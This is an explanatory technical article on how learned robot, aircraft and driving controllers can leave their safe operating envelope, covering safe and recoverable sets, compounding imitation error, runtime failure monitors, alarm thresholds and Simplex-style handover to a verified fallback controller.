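# How a learned controller can recover after leaving its safe operating envelope

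## What a safe operating envelope is, and what it means to leave it

A controller is a program that steers a physical system. It reads sensors, computes a command, sends the command to motors, brakes or control surfaces, and then reads the sensors again. Engineers call this feedback control, or closed-loop control, because each new command depends on what the earlier ones did. A thermostat works this way. In open-loop control, such as a toaster on a timer, the commands follow a preset sequence whatever happens.

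Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that turns measurements into commands. A learned controller, or policy, gets its rule from training instead. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers until the outputs match a set of examples (imitation learning) or earn a high score by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) finds that the most compelling results in robot manipulation so far have come from imitation learning, where a network trained on many demonstrations maps sensor readings to motor targets. According to Agia, open-ended variety in the surroundings, conditions that differ from the training data, and small errors that build on one another undermine such policies in use.

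The operating envelope of a controller is the range of states and conditions in which its developers have shown that it works. A state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one instant. *Non-linear Analysis and Control Proposal for In-flight Loss-of-control* (Cunis, Burlion and Condomines, 2017) uses twelve numbers for an aircraft: three for the speed and direction of flight, three for attitude, three for rates of rotation and three for position. A gust, a collision or the controller's own accumulated errors can push the state outside the envelope. Whether the system can then recover depends on several other regions of the state space, which are easy to confuse.

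### The regions inside and around the envelope

The simplest region is the set of states within the system's limits where, for example, the car isn't touching anything, the robot's joints are within their range, or the aircraft's speed is neither too low nor too high. These limits describe only the present moment. A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a long wall ten metres ahead is within its limits, but it can't avoid hitting the wall.

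*Aircraft Accident Prevention*, a NASA-funded analysis by Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues, defines the safe set as the largest "control-invariant" region inside the limits, meaning that from any state in the region, some available control can keep the system there forever. From a state within the limits but outside the safe set, the system will cross a limit sooner or later, "no matter how clever the pilot or the control system".

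That definition assumes the best control the hardware allows, and a real policy usually falls short of it. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, therefore define the feasible set of a particular policy as the states from which that policy, without intervention, keeps the vehicle within its limits at every future time. One can find this set by starting with every state within the limits, removing those from which the policy's next action leads outside, and then repeatedly removing states that lead to a removed state until there are no more to remove. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network in traffic, so Guan and Li train another network to estimate the feasible set.

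The recoverable set surrounds the feasible set. It contains the states from which the policy would eventually fail, but another sequence of actions could bring the system safely back into the feasible set in finite time. The method named in Guan and Li's title uses both definitions because it changes a driving policy's outputs only in recoverable states.

Papers define "safe set" differently. Guan and Li use it for the states within the limits, and use "maximal feasible set" for what Kwatny and colleagues call the safe set. The stricter definition is more useful for recovery, because a system can be within the limits and still be unable to avoid crossing them.

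Another region consists of the states that the training data cover. Engineers call a state out-of-distribution when it is unlike anything in those data. The covered region has no fixed relation to the others, because its shape depends on where the demonstrators happened to drive, fly or reach.

### An example in one dimension

A system with a single state, x, illustrates the differences. The state changes at the rate x' = x + u, where u is the control and time is in seconds. Without control, x moves away from zero at a rate proportional to its size, much as a broom balanced on a palm falls faster the further it leans. The actuator is limited to |u| ≤ 1, and the system must keep |x| ≤ 2.

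Suppose training has produced the policy u = −2x, with the strength of the push capped at 0.5. The cap represents a common situation in which the demonstrations contained only gentle corrections, so the policy never makes a hard one.

While |x| is below 0.25, the cap has no effect, the system obeys x' = −x, and any deviation shrinks toward zero. Above 0.25, the push stays at 0.5, so x' = x − 0.5 for positive x, and the negative side mirrors this. The system returns toward zero only while x is below 0.5, where that rate is negative. At x = 0.6, x keeps growing even though the policy pushes it toward zero.

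The hardest push available gives x' = x − 1, so the controller can reduce x only when x is below 1. Above 1, x keeps growing even under that push.

| Region | Distance of x from zero | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible set of the policy | up to 0.5 | The policy keeps the system within its limits unaided |
| Recoverable set | more than 0.5, less than 1 | The policy fails, but full authority brings the system back |
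| Safe set | up to 1 | Some control keeps the system within its limits for ever |
| Within the limits | up to 2 | From 1 outwards, no control brings the system back |

At exactly 1, the strongest push can hold the system still but cannot bring it back, so that point is in the safe set but not the recoverable set.

Recovery also takes time. Under full authority, the gap between x and 1 grows by a factor of e every second, and the learned policy can safely resume once the gap reaches 0.5. From x = 0.9, the gap has to grow fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, which takes ln 5, or about 1.6 seconds. From x = 0.99, recovery takes about 3.9 seconds. Close to the edge of the recoverable set, a small difference in the starting state can add a lot of time to the recovery.

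If nobody intervenes at x = 0.9, the learned policy lets the system drift past 1 after about 0.22 seconds and past the limit at 2 after 1.3 seconds. For more than a second in between, every reading is within limits, but the system can no longer be kept from crossing the limit. Designs that keep a simpler, trusted controller in reserve, such as the Simplex architecture, have to switch to it before x passes 1.

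### Familiar states and safe states

A state can resemble the training data and still be unsafe. Kwatny and colleagues' analysis of NASA's Generic Transport Model, a 5.5 per cent scale model of an airliner, provides an example. They specified an envelope of speeds between 90 and 240 feet per second and flight paths no steeper than 22 degrees up or down, then computed the safe set inside it for the available thrust and elevator movement. One corner of the envelope, where the aircraft is slow and already descending steeply, fell outside the safe set. The wings cannot generate enough lift there, so even with maximum thrust and maximum elevator the flight path steepens past the 22-degree limit. A policy trained on samples from the whole envelope would have many such states in its training data, but no action it could output from them would keep the aircraft inside the envelope.

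*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example of the opposite case. It describes a simulated system that is hard to imitate but stable, meaning that the effects of any disturbance fade on their own. The expert held one coordinate at zero throughout, so the demonstrations contained no other value of it. The experiment compared trained imitators with two crude alternatives, sending no control and sending random noise. Both alternatives strayed further from the expert's path at first, but their errors did not accumulate, and over the whole run they did better than every learned policy in the comparison. The unfamiliar states were harmless because the system's own dynamics brought it back.

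### Why learned controllers seldom return unaided

Skilled demonstrators rarely get into trouble, so recordings of them contain few examples of recovering from it. When a policy trained on such recordings makes a small error, the system enters a state slightly unlike the training data. The policy's output is likely to be a little worse there, which leads to a state even less like the training data, a process researchers call compounding error.

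The classical result is from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, who showed that the guarantee for plain imitation worsens with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it compactly. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in a state the expert would visit, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

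J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J(π) is the total expected cost of the learned policy and J(π*) that of the expert. If errors did no lasting damage the extra cost would be only about Tε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square comes from. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy is completely lost from then on, all the remaining steps are spoiled too. With an error rate ε of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, independent mistakes would spoil 0.1 steps on average, while a policy that never recovers from its first mistake would spoil about 4.9. Doubling the run to 200 steps nearly quadruples the latter average, to about 18.8. The same paper proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can beat this quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert as it learns.

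The most helpful assumption is that the expert can recover quickly from a mistake. Ross and colleagues define u as the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate ε on the states it visits itself then incurs at most uTε extra cost over T steps. If the expert can get back on track within a few steps, u is a small constant and this bound grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can grow as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. Their remedy, the DAgger algorithm, has the expert label the states that the learner reaches, so that the training data come to include the states its mistakes lead to.

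These older bounds suit problems with a limited set of actions, each clearly right or wrong. Steering angles and motor torques vary continuously, and an imitator almost never matches them exactly. In 2025, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that execution error in this setting can grow exponentially with the length of the task, considerably worse than in the older bounds. This can happen even when the system and the expert's control of it are both stable and the expert is smooth and predictable. The result covers any method that learns only from expert recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy.

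The idea behind the proof is to consider two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's control stabilises its own system but destabilises the other, and the recordings do not contain enough information to tell which system is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would be a bad imitation. A policy that copies the recordings closely will destabilise one of the two systems, causing small errors to multiply there.

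*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes exponential compounding as an execution error at least C^T times the error on the expert's own states, where T is the number of steps and C is greater than 1. With C = 1.1, that factor is nearly 14,000 after 100 steps. The paper analyses two ways to avoid this growth, action chunking and exploratory data collection.

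In action chunking, the policy outputs a short sequence of actions and executes all of it before reading the sensors again. Using less feedback helps in a stable system because an imperfect policy's responses to feedback add error, while the system's own stability shrinks the error as a chunk runs. For many robots, the system the policy controls is stable because the policy only outputs a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there.

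Simchowitz and colleagues show that when a system is unstable without control, like the one-dimensional example above, no choice of algorithm or network is enough if the only data are the expert's ordinary recordings, so the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during demonstration, so that the data include small departures and the expert's corrections of them. In simulated running and walking tasks, this did about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

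The exponential results are worst cases: on some systems, every imitator of the stated kind fails, but a given robot may not be one of those systems. Still, the results explain why a policy's feasible set can be much smaller than its test scores suggest, since those scores usually come from states near the expert's path. In the one-dimensional example, the policy looks faultless up to 0.5, but if the system slips to 0.51, recovery is impossible 3.9 seconds later.

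### How aviation defines an upset and loss of control

Airliners have the best-documented vocabulary for leaving an envelope. An industry working group formally introduced the term "upset" in 2004, according to the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook*, because it wanted one word for what pilots had variously called an unusual attitude or a loss of control. (The FAA is the US Federal Aviation Administration.) The FAA's *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017), guidance for airlines, gives the numbers. An aircraft is in an upset when it unintentionally exceeds any of these:

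- 25 degrees nose up
- 10 degrees nose down
- 45 degrees of bank

Flying within those angles at a speed inappropriate for the conditions also counts.

The upset thresholds leave a margin around routine flying. FlightGlobal's *Flight upsets* puts a normal climb at no more than about 17 degrees nose up and a normal turn at about 25 degrees of bank. An envelope also depends on the vehicle and the work it does. The same upset attitudes might be unchallenging for a fighter or an aerobatic aeroplane, according to *Flight upsets*.

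When fixed thresholds defined an upset, most recovery practice began only after the simulator had passed them, and pilots paid little attention to how the aircraft had got there. The *Airplane Upset Prevention and Recovery Training Aid* (2017), which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) wrote with five aircraft manufacturers, dropped the thresholds and treats any unintentional divergence from the parameters of normal operation as an upset. The FAA kept its thresholds and uses a separate term, "developing upset condition", for an aircraft that is leaving its intended path but has not yet crossed one.

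Loss of control is harder to define. Kwatny and colleagues point out that pilots generally report it when the aircraft does not respond as they expect, so the label depends partly on the pilot's experience. Wilborn and Foster tried to measure it using five envelopes, each defined by two variables (bank and pitch, for instance). They count a flight that leaves three or more envelopes as loss of control, and one that leaves two as borderline. This method classifies accidents after they happen but does not explain what causes them.

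Kwatny and colleagues use the safe set to define loss of control more strictly. An aircraft loses control when it leaves the safe set, and from there it will leave its flight envelope whatever the pilot does. They add that it may still be recoverable. An aircraft can spend some time outside its envelope and return if it has enough height and its structure holds, whereas in the one-dimensional example crossing 2 counts as final failure.

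In simulation, the model aircraft stalled in a turn at about 85 feet per second and went into a spin. Ten seconds later the controls were reset to the values for steady flight at 90 feet per second, and the aircraft stabilised after falling about 1,400 feet. If distances scale with the aircraft's size, a full-size airliner would need roughly 25,000 feet for the same manoeuvre. The test did not cover whether the structure would survive, though the peak acceleration appeared to stay below 2 g, twice the acceleration due to gravity. The run suggests that this design can physically recover from far outside the envelope if it has enough altitude.

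The envelope also depends on the controller. In *Analysis of Control Strategies for Aircraft Flight Upset Recovery*, Crespo, Kenny and colleagues studied the same NASA model to find the states from which a given control strategy can return it safely to level flight. One of their controllers, designed around a single cruise condition, followed commands well in normal flight. At a higher angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the same commands produced uncommanded pitch oscillations, and the aircraft became unstable in roll and yaw. They then built two controllers that blend separate designs for cruise, stall and post-stall flight. Both stabilised the aircraft at every equilibrium they examined between 2 and 30 degrees angle of attack.

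Cunis and colleagues formally define recovery as the task of finding a control law that brings an aircraft from outside its flight envelope to inside it within a finite time and keeps it there afterwards. They propose judging control laws by how long the return takes, which starting states they work from, and what undesired states the aircraft passes through on the way. Staying inside is the demanding part. An aircraft that re-enters its envelope in the slow, steeply descending corner that Kwatny and colleagues mapped has not recovered, because it is about to leave again.

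## Detecting that the controller has left its envelope

Recovery can begin only after a monitor signals that it is needed. The monitor runs alongside the policy, computes a score from the data available to it, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Ideally, the alarm comes after the system leaves the policy's feasible set but before it leaves the recoverable set, which in the one-dimensional example is between x = 0.5 and x = 1. Monitors differ mainly in what they score.

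### Limits on physical measurements

The simplest monitor compares sensor readings with fixed limits and outputs yes or no. The FAA's upset thresholds for pitch and bank are limits of this kind. The check is fast, and an engineer can tell what it will do by reading the rule. However, it misses anything the sensors don't measure. For example, a robot that has put a cup down in the wrong place may still have every joint well within its range.

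The alarm can also come too late. In the one-dimensional example, an alarm at the limit of 2 would sound only after recovery had become impossible, and the designer would need to know the policy's feasible set to place it at 0.5 instead.

### Distance from the training data

Other monitors score how much the policy's inputs, such as camera images, differ from the training data. These monitors need only recordings of normal operation.

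One such number is reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. After training on ordinary inputs, it rebuilds those well and strange ones badly, so the size of the error can serve as the score. In the forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, one commenter describes a factory robot that chases a dropped part and opens an emergency exit. An autoencoder trained on factory scenes rebuilds daylight and open sky badly, so the error jumps and a simpler controller stops the robot. Another commenter objects that the autoencoder might rebuild a new machine on the factory floor well, even though the robot has never worked beside one and may respond to it wrongly.

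A second option is to measure the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its inputs. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) test a version that sorts the training embeddings into 64 clusters and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest cluster centre. Their own score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn ordinary observations into standard random noise. The score is the squared size of the network's output, which is unusually large for an unfamiliar observation.

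A third option is to measure disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Where the training data determine the right action, the networks should agree. Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) instead makes four altered copies of one trained policy by adding small random changes to its weights. The score is the variance among the five actions proposed by the original and its copies, and the robot executes only the original's action. The variance can be low even when that action is wrong, because copies of one policy can make the same mistake.

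Lee and Har tested this on 6,000 simulated runs under changed conditions. They report the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. The probability was 0.96 on one set of tasks with relocated objects but only 0.64 on another. A cluster-distance monitor scored 0.37 on that second set, meaning it tended to rate failed runs as more familiar than successful ones.

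### Predicted failure

A monitor can also learn to predict failure directly. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) works with vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It reads the model's activations and outputs a score for how likely the run is to fail. It is trained on successful and failed runs, each with one label for the whole run, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. *SAFE* finds that the activations of failing runs fall in a similar region even when the tasks differ, so a detector might work on new tasks. The detector can still miss kinds of failure that were not in its training runs, and collecting failures is expensive or dangerous for many machines.

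### Consistency of successive plans

Many robot policies plan a chunk of actions, execute part of it, and plan again. If a policy plans 16 steps and executes eight, the second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same eight steps, so a monitor can compare them. A robot whose successive plans keep switching routes around an obstacle is likely to hit it.

STAC, the consistency monitor in Agia's thesis, draws a batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the old batch and the new one. It adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total is too high. It uses batches because many policies sample at random from several good options, such as passing on the left or the right, so comparing two single plans would cause false alarms. STAC misses failures in which the policy's plans are consistent and confident but wrong.

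### Progress on the task

To catch failures of that sort, Agia uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model receives the video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It reasons about the robot's progress and answers "ok" or "failure". It needs no examples of failure, but it can miss small, sudden errors, and it is slow. GPT-4o, the model in these tests, took 14 seconds on average to respond. When it saw only a single image instead of the video, it classed every successful run in one task as a failure. Newer models may well be faster and more accurate.

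### Setting the threshold

Most of these scores have no natural threshold. Recent robot monitors usually get one from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a batch of successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use a simple version:

1. Collect N successful runs of the policy.
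2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Choose α, the acceptable probability of a false alarm during a successful run.
4. Sort the N peaks from lowest to highest, and take as the threshold the peak in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 19 runs and an α of 5 per cent, the position is 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It sets off the alarm only if its peak ranks highest, which has a probability of 1 in 20.

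This argument holds however bad the score is. A monitor that output one random number per run would have the same guarantee but catch only about 5 per cent of failures. Agia notes that a guarantee on catching failures would also require failed runs for calibration. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over possible batches of calibration runs. With 19 runs, about one batch in seven gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate exceeds 10 per cent (0.9^19 ≈ 0.135).

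Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary during the run, since a score that is normal at one stage of a task may be alarming at another. They set the threshold at each moment by averaging the scores of successful runs and adding a margin wide enough that, with 95 per cent probability, a new successful run's score stays below the threshold from start to finish.

### Tests on robots

Agia's full monitor, Sentinel, runs the consistency check and the vision-language model side by side and raises an alarm if either does. The thresholds were set using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real one. In a simulation where two mobile robots close a box, the consistency check caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 6 per cent of successful runs. On average, the alarm came about 7 seconds into a failed run under familiar conditions and nearly 15 seconds into one where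 the box had unfamiliar dimensions. In tests where most failures involved the robots steadily doing the wrong thing, the consistency check alone caught only 44 per cent of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised that to 93 per cent, with a 7 per cent increase in false alarms.

The real task was pushing a chair, with ten failed runs and ten successful ones. The consistency check caught eight failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a detector that catches three-quarters of failures on average would catch all ten about one time in 18.

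Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. They compared nine scores for detecting failure on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and wiping up a spill, with up to 2,000 test runs per simulated setting and up to 50 per real one. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised a camera by 10 centimetres mid-run, crumpled the towel, or swapped it for one of a new colour. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robots, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These figures appear to use whichever score did best in each setting, so an operator choosing one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

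The logpZO score performed most consistently. Agia's consistency check looked considerably worse here than in the thesis. In nearly all the simulated settings, its average alarm came later than the time a successful run took to finish, and it needed 1.45 seconds of computation per step, against about 0.04 for logpZO. The alarms were late partly because the check's running total has to exceed what a successful run accumulates by its end.

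*SAFE* tests its detector on tasks it was not trained on. Across the simulated benchmarks, the detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the best distance-based alternative. It also performed best on a real robot arm, in a test of 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each. It adds less than a millisecond per step. People also marked when they thought each simulated failure had happened or needed intervention, and *SAFE* reports that alarms could come before that point.

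Huang and colleagues report the highest detection rate with few false alarms. Their monitor learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image should change over the next few steps, given the commanded movements, and scores how far the real image differs from that prediction. It can therefore detect when the instrument doesn't do what the policy commanded, which a monitor that checks only the policy's plans would miss. They tested it on four surgery-like tasks, two of them on a physical surgical robot, with 320 failures of 20 kinds. Using the wrist camera, it caught 95.6 per cent of failures, with false alarms in 2.5 per cent of successful runs. The averages over four separately trained versions were 93.4 and 4.7 per cent. However, the researchers induced 230 of the failures, for instance by forcing the gripper open, and these may be easier to detect than failures that arise naturally.

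For recovery, the timing of an alarm matters as much as the detection rate. The surgical monitor's alarm came on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began. Agia writes that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the alarm sounds as a part slips from the gripper. A robot arm can often pick up what it has dropped, but an aircraft or a car may be unrecoverable by the time the alarm sounds. Accuracy figures for whole runs can hide late alarms, because an alarm at any point in a failed run counts as correct. *FailureSpot* (2026) instead measures accuracy at each time step and compares the time of the alarm with the true onset of failure.

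### When conditions change

The conformal guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. According to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), this assumption breaks when the environment or operator behaviour changes, hardware wears or sensors drift. The guarantee therefore cannot be relied on when conditions have changed, which is when a monitor is most useful.

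The threshold can then be too high or too low. When Xu and colleagues calibrated on familiar conditions and tested on the crumpled or differently coloured towels, several monitors flagged almost every run, including the successes. Those successes were often slow and jerky, and the researchers suggest perhaps counting them as failures. Calibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but an operator must first know what the new setting is.

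A detector can also miss failures. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the *SAFE* detector on a real robot with new objects, clutter and different lighting. The paper reports F1, which combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of failures caught. For one policy, the detector scored 0.41, while always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. To score that much lower, the detector must have missed many of the failures.

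The proposed remedy is to rerun the policy with added clutter and reworded instructions, then use those runs to train and calibrate the detector. This raised the score for that policy to 0.54, still worse than always predicting failure. For a second policy, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. The added runs make the calibration more realistic, but they don't restore the guarantee for kinds of changes they don't include.

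### Why most alarms can be false

In many of these tests, about half the runs failed. A deployed controller should spend nearly all its time inside its envelope, so even if the detector's error rates stay the same, a larger share of its alarms will be false.

Suppose that 1 state in 1,000 is outside the envelope, and that the monitor correctly classifies 92 per cent of the states outside it and 92 per cent of those inside. Out of 100,000 states, 100 are outside, and the monitor flags 92 of them. It also wrongly flags 8 per cent of the 99,900 states inside, which is 7,992. Only 92 of the 8,084 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 88. At ten readings a second, the monitor would raise roughly 48 false alarms a minute.

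The same arithmetic applies to whole runs. If Huang and colleagues' monitor kept its detection rate of 95.6 per cent and its false alarm rate of 2.5 per cent in a setting where 1 run in 1,000 failed, about 1 alarm in 27 would be genuine.

One remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. This helps less when successive errors are correlated, and they usually are, because glare that causes a false alarm in one video frame is still there in the next. The table compares independent errors with a case where 80 per cent of false alarms, and 98 per cent of correct ones, are followed immediately by another. It assumes that the state stays either inside or outside the envelope throughout, and "caught" means caught at the first opportunity.

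| Alarms required in a row | Genuine alarms, independent errors | Departures caught | Genuine alarms, correlated errors | Departures caught | Added delay at ten readings a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 88 | 92% | 1 in 88 | 92% | none |
| 2 | 1 in 9 | 85% | 1 in 72 | 90% | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 3 in 5 | 78% | 1 in 59 | 88% | 0.2 s |
| 5 | nearly all | 66% | 1 in 40 | 85% | 0.4 s |

Requiring three alarms in a row makes a nearly useless monitor fairly good when its errors are independent, but helps little when they are correlated, and the delay is the same in both cases.

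Even a 0.2-second delay in detection can matter. In the one-dimensional example, a system at x = 0.9 under the learned policy reaches 0.989 in that time. Full authority can still bring it back, but the recovery takes 3.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 for an immediate response. After a 0.4-second delay, the system would be past 1, where recovery is impossible.

Some monitors use a softer form of the same idea. Lee and Har average the last five scores to reduce the effect of brief fluctuations, and Agia's running total has a similar effect. Neither helps much against an error that persists. A second monitor whose errors have different causes would help more, if the system acted only when both raised an alarm. Sentinel instead acts when either of its monitors raises an alarm, which catches more failures but adds false alarms.

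### Whether to detect unfamiliarity or failure

Researchers disagree about what a monitor should look for. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should catch the model's errors, which is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs did not identify the one best at catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) takes up the same distinction for landing aircraft by camera.

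In Agia's box-closing task, the policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs with unfamiliar boxes, but all three monitors based on embedding distance raised a false alarm in every successful run. Such a monitor would be close to useless for a general-purpose robot, which constantly meets new tasks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) add in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of these methods don't properly measure unfamiliarity either. A network can be uncertain about an ambiguous input of a familiar kind, so high uncertainty alone does not show that an input is new.

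Xu and colleagues point out that failures are too varied to collect in advance, so a detector trained on past failures may not recognise the next one. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives a more basic reason why such a detector could fail. A robot learns to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase there. Its training data are compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. A failure predictor trained on the same uncluttered surface would have the same gap. Plaut concludes that the system should recognise that the situation is unfamiliar and act cautiously or ask for help.

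Detecting that a controller has left its envelope can be difficult, as Plaut's own results show. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right-hand wall. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it. Two established detection methods, one of them an ensemble, were no better than random choice at deciding when to ask for help. A simpler rule, asking when the agent's most probable action has a low probability, did better. But *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), which studies the same game, finds that signals from the agent's own action probabilities tend to come only after the mistake. In an earlier CoinRun experiment, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), disagreement among five agents improved predictions of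 a catastrophe, but the gain was clearest when the danger was one step away.

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a monitor that first uses a conformal threshold to flag anything unusual, then uses a vision-language model to discard the anomalies that don't threaten the task.

For recovery, predicted failure is in principle the better target, because a state can be new to the policy and still lie inside its feasible set. But a failure predictor is also a learned model with limits, as Rajaprakash and colleagues' results show. A sensible design might therefore trust a prediction of safety only when the input resembles the predictor's training data. It would treat an unfamiliar input as a reason to slow down or leave more margin, but not as a failure.

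## Transferring control and handing it back

An alarm helps only if another controller can take over while recovery is still possible. The Simplex architecture is the usual way to arrange this. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for upgrading control software while the system keeps running. A learned controller resembles an untested upgrade in that it may perform better than the old controller, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe in every state.

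### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system contains a capable controller that nobody has verified, a simpler one that engineers have verified, and a switch that decides whose commands reach the actuators. At every time step:

1. The capable controller reads the state and computes a command.
2. The switch predicts where that command would take the system by the next step.
3. If the trusted controller could still keep the system safe from there, the switch passes the command on.
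4. If not, the switch discards the command and gives control to the trusted controller.

The switch therefore needs a description of the trusted controller's own feasible set. Phan, Grosu and colleagues call this set the trusted controller's recoverable region in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, and illustrate it with a small rover whose trusted controller starts by braking as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it is inside the region as long as the nearest obstacle is further away than that.

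The trusted controller doesn't have to be good at the task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex, and it allows the trusted controller to be simple enough to verify. The drawback is that the vehicle may stay safe but not reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such designs check for immediate dangers such as collisions, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its trip.

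### Computing the switching boundary

For a braking rover, the boundary is a single formula. Lal, McKinnis and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Switching Logic for Recoverability of Aircraft Controller*, computed one for a fixed-wing test aircraft flown by a neural network. Their trusted controller is a linear quadratic regulator, which multiplies the aircraft's deviations from steady flight by a fixed matrix, K, to get its command. If x is the list of deviations, the command is −Kx, and a linear model of the aircraft under this controller is

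x' = (A − BK)x,

where A describes how the aircraft moves by itself and B how the controls affect it.

The researchers started from a safe zone based on earlier flights without problems. It allows deviations of about 5 degrees in angle of attack, 15 degrees in pitch and 45 degrees in bank, with similar limits on speed, sideslip and rotation. They assume the linear controller never lets the aircraft stall inside this zone. But the zone is conservative, so a switch that enforced it would often interrupt the network unnecessarily.

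To enlarge the zone, they looked for states outside it from which the linear controller would bring the aircraft back within a fixed time T. These states and the original zone together make up the zone's backward reachable set. One can find this set by running the model in reverse from every state in the zone, following x' = −(A − BK)x for up to T.

The same calculation is easy in the one-dimensional system x' = x + u. Let the safe zone be |x| ≤ 0.5, and let the trusted controller push toward zero with full strength. The controller can return the system to the zone within T seconds from any state with |x| ≤ 1 − 0.5e^(−T). That limit is 0.65 for T = 0.35, 0.82 for T = 1 and 0.93 for T = 2, and it stays below 1 for any T.

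No known algorithm computes the enlarged zone exactly for the aircraft, so Lal and colleagues compute the reversed zone at a series of separate moments and combine the results. This misses some recoverable states, but including too many states would be worse, because the switch would then let the network enter states from which the aircraft might not return in time.

In the test, the switch ran on the aircraft's real flight computer, connected to a simulated aircraft that flew about one lap of a course. The course had sharp turns because the network was so stable on ordinary courses that the switch would rarely have been needed. With the smallest enlargement (T = 0.05 in the model's time units), the linear controller was in control for 220 of 3,401 steps. With the largest (T = 0.35), it was in control for only 56, and the network's share of the flight rose from 93.5 to 98.4 per cent.

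The guarantee still allows the aircraft to stall, provided it returns to the zone within T. It also depends on a linear model, which is most accurate near steady flight and least accurate in a stall. Low-cost sensors can't measure angle of attack or sideslip directly, so the flight computer must estimate them. Lal and colleagues warn that these estimates can go wrong very quickly in a large disturbance, when the switch depends on them most.

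### How much delay the switch can afford

Delay tightens the boundary further. If the switch acts on an outdated state, it can leave the network in control of an aircraft that is already in trouble. Lal and colleagues rewrote their code from Python into C++, a faster language, partly to reduce this delay.

The longest allowable delay is easy to calculate for the one-dimensional system. At x = 0.6, the learned policy's push of 0.5 is too weak, so the distance between x and 0.5 grows by a factor of e every second. It grows from 0.1 to 0.5 in ln 5, or about 1.6 seconds, at which point x reaches 1, and after that rescue is impossible. The combined delay of the sensors, the monitor, the switch and the actuator therefore has to fit within 1.6 seconds.

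| Total delay | x when the full push begins | Further time needed to return to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.2 s |
| 0.5 s | 0.66 | 0.4 s |
| 1.0 s | 0.77 | 0.8 s |
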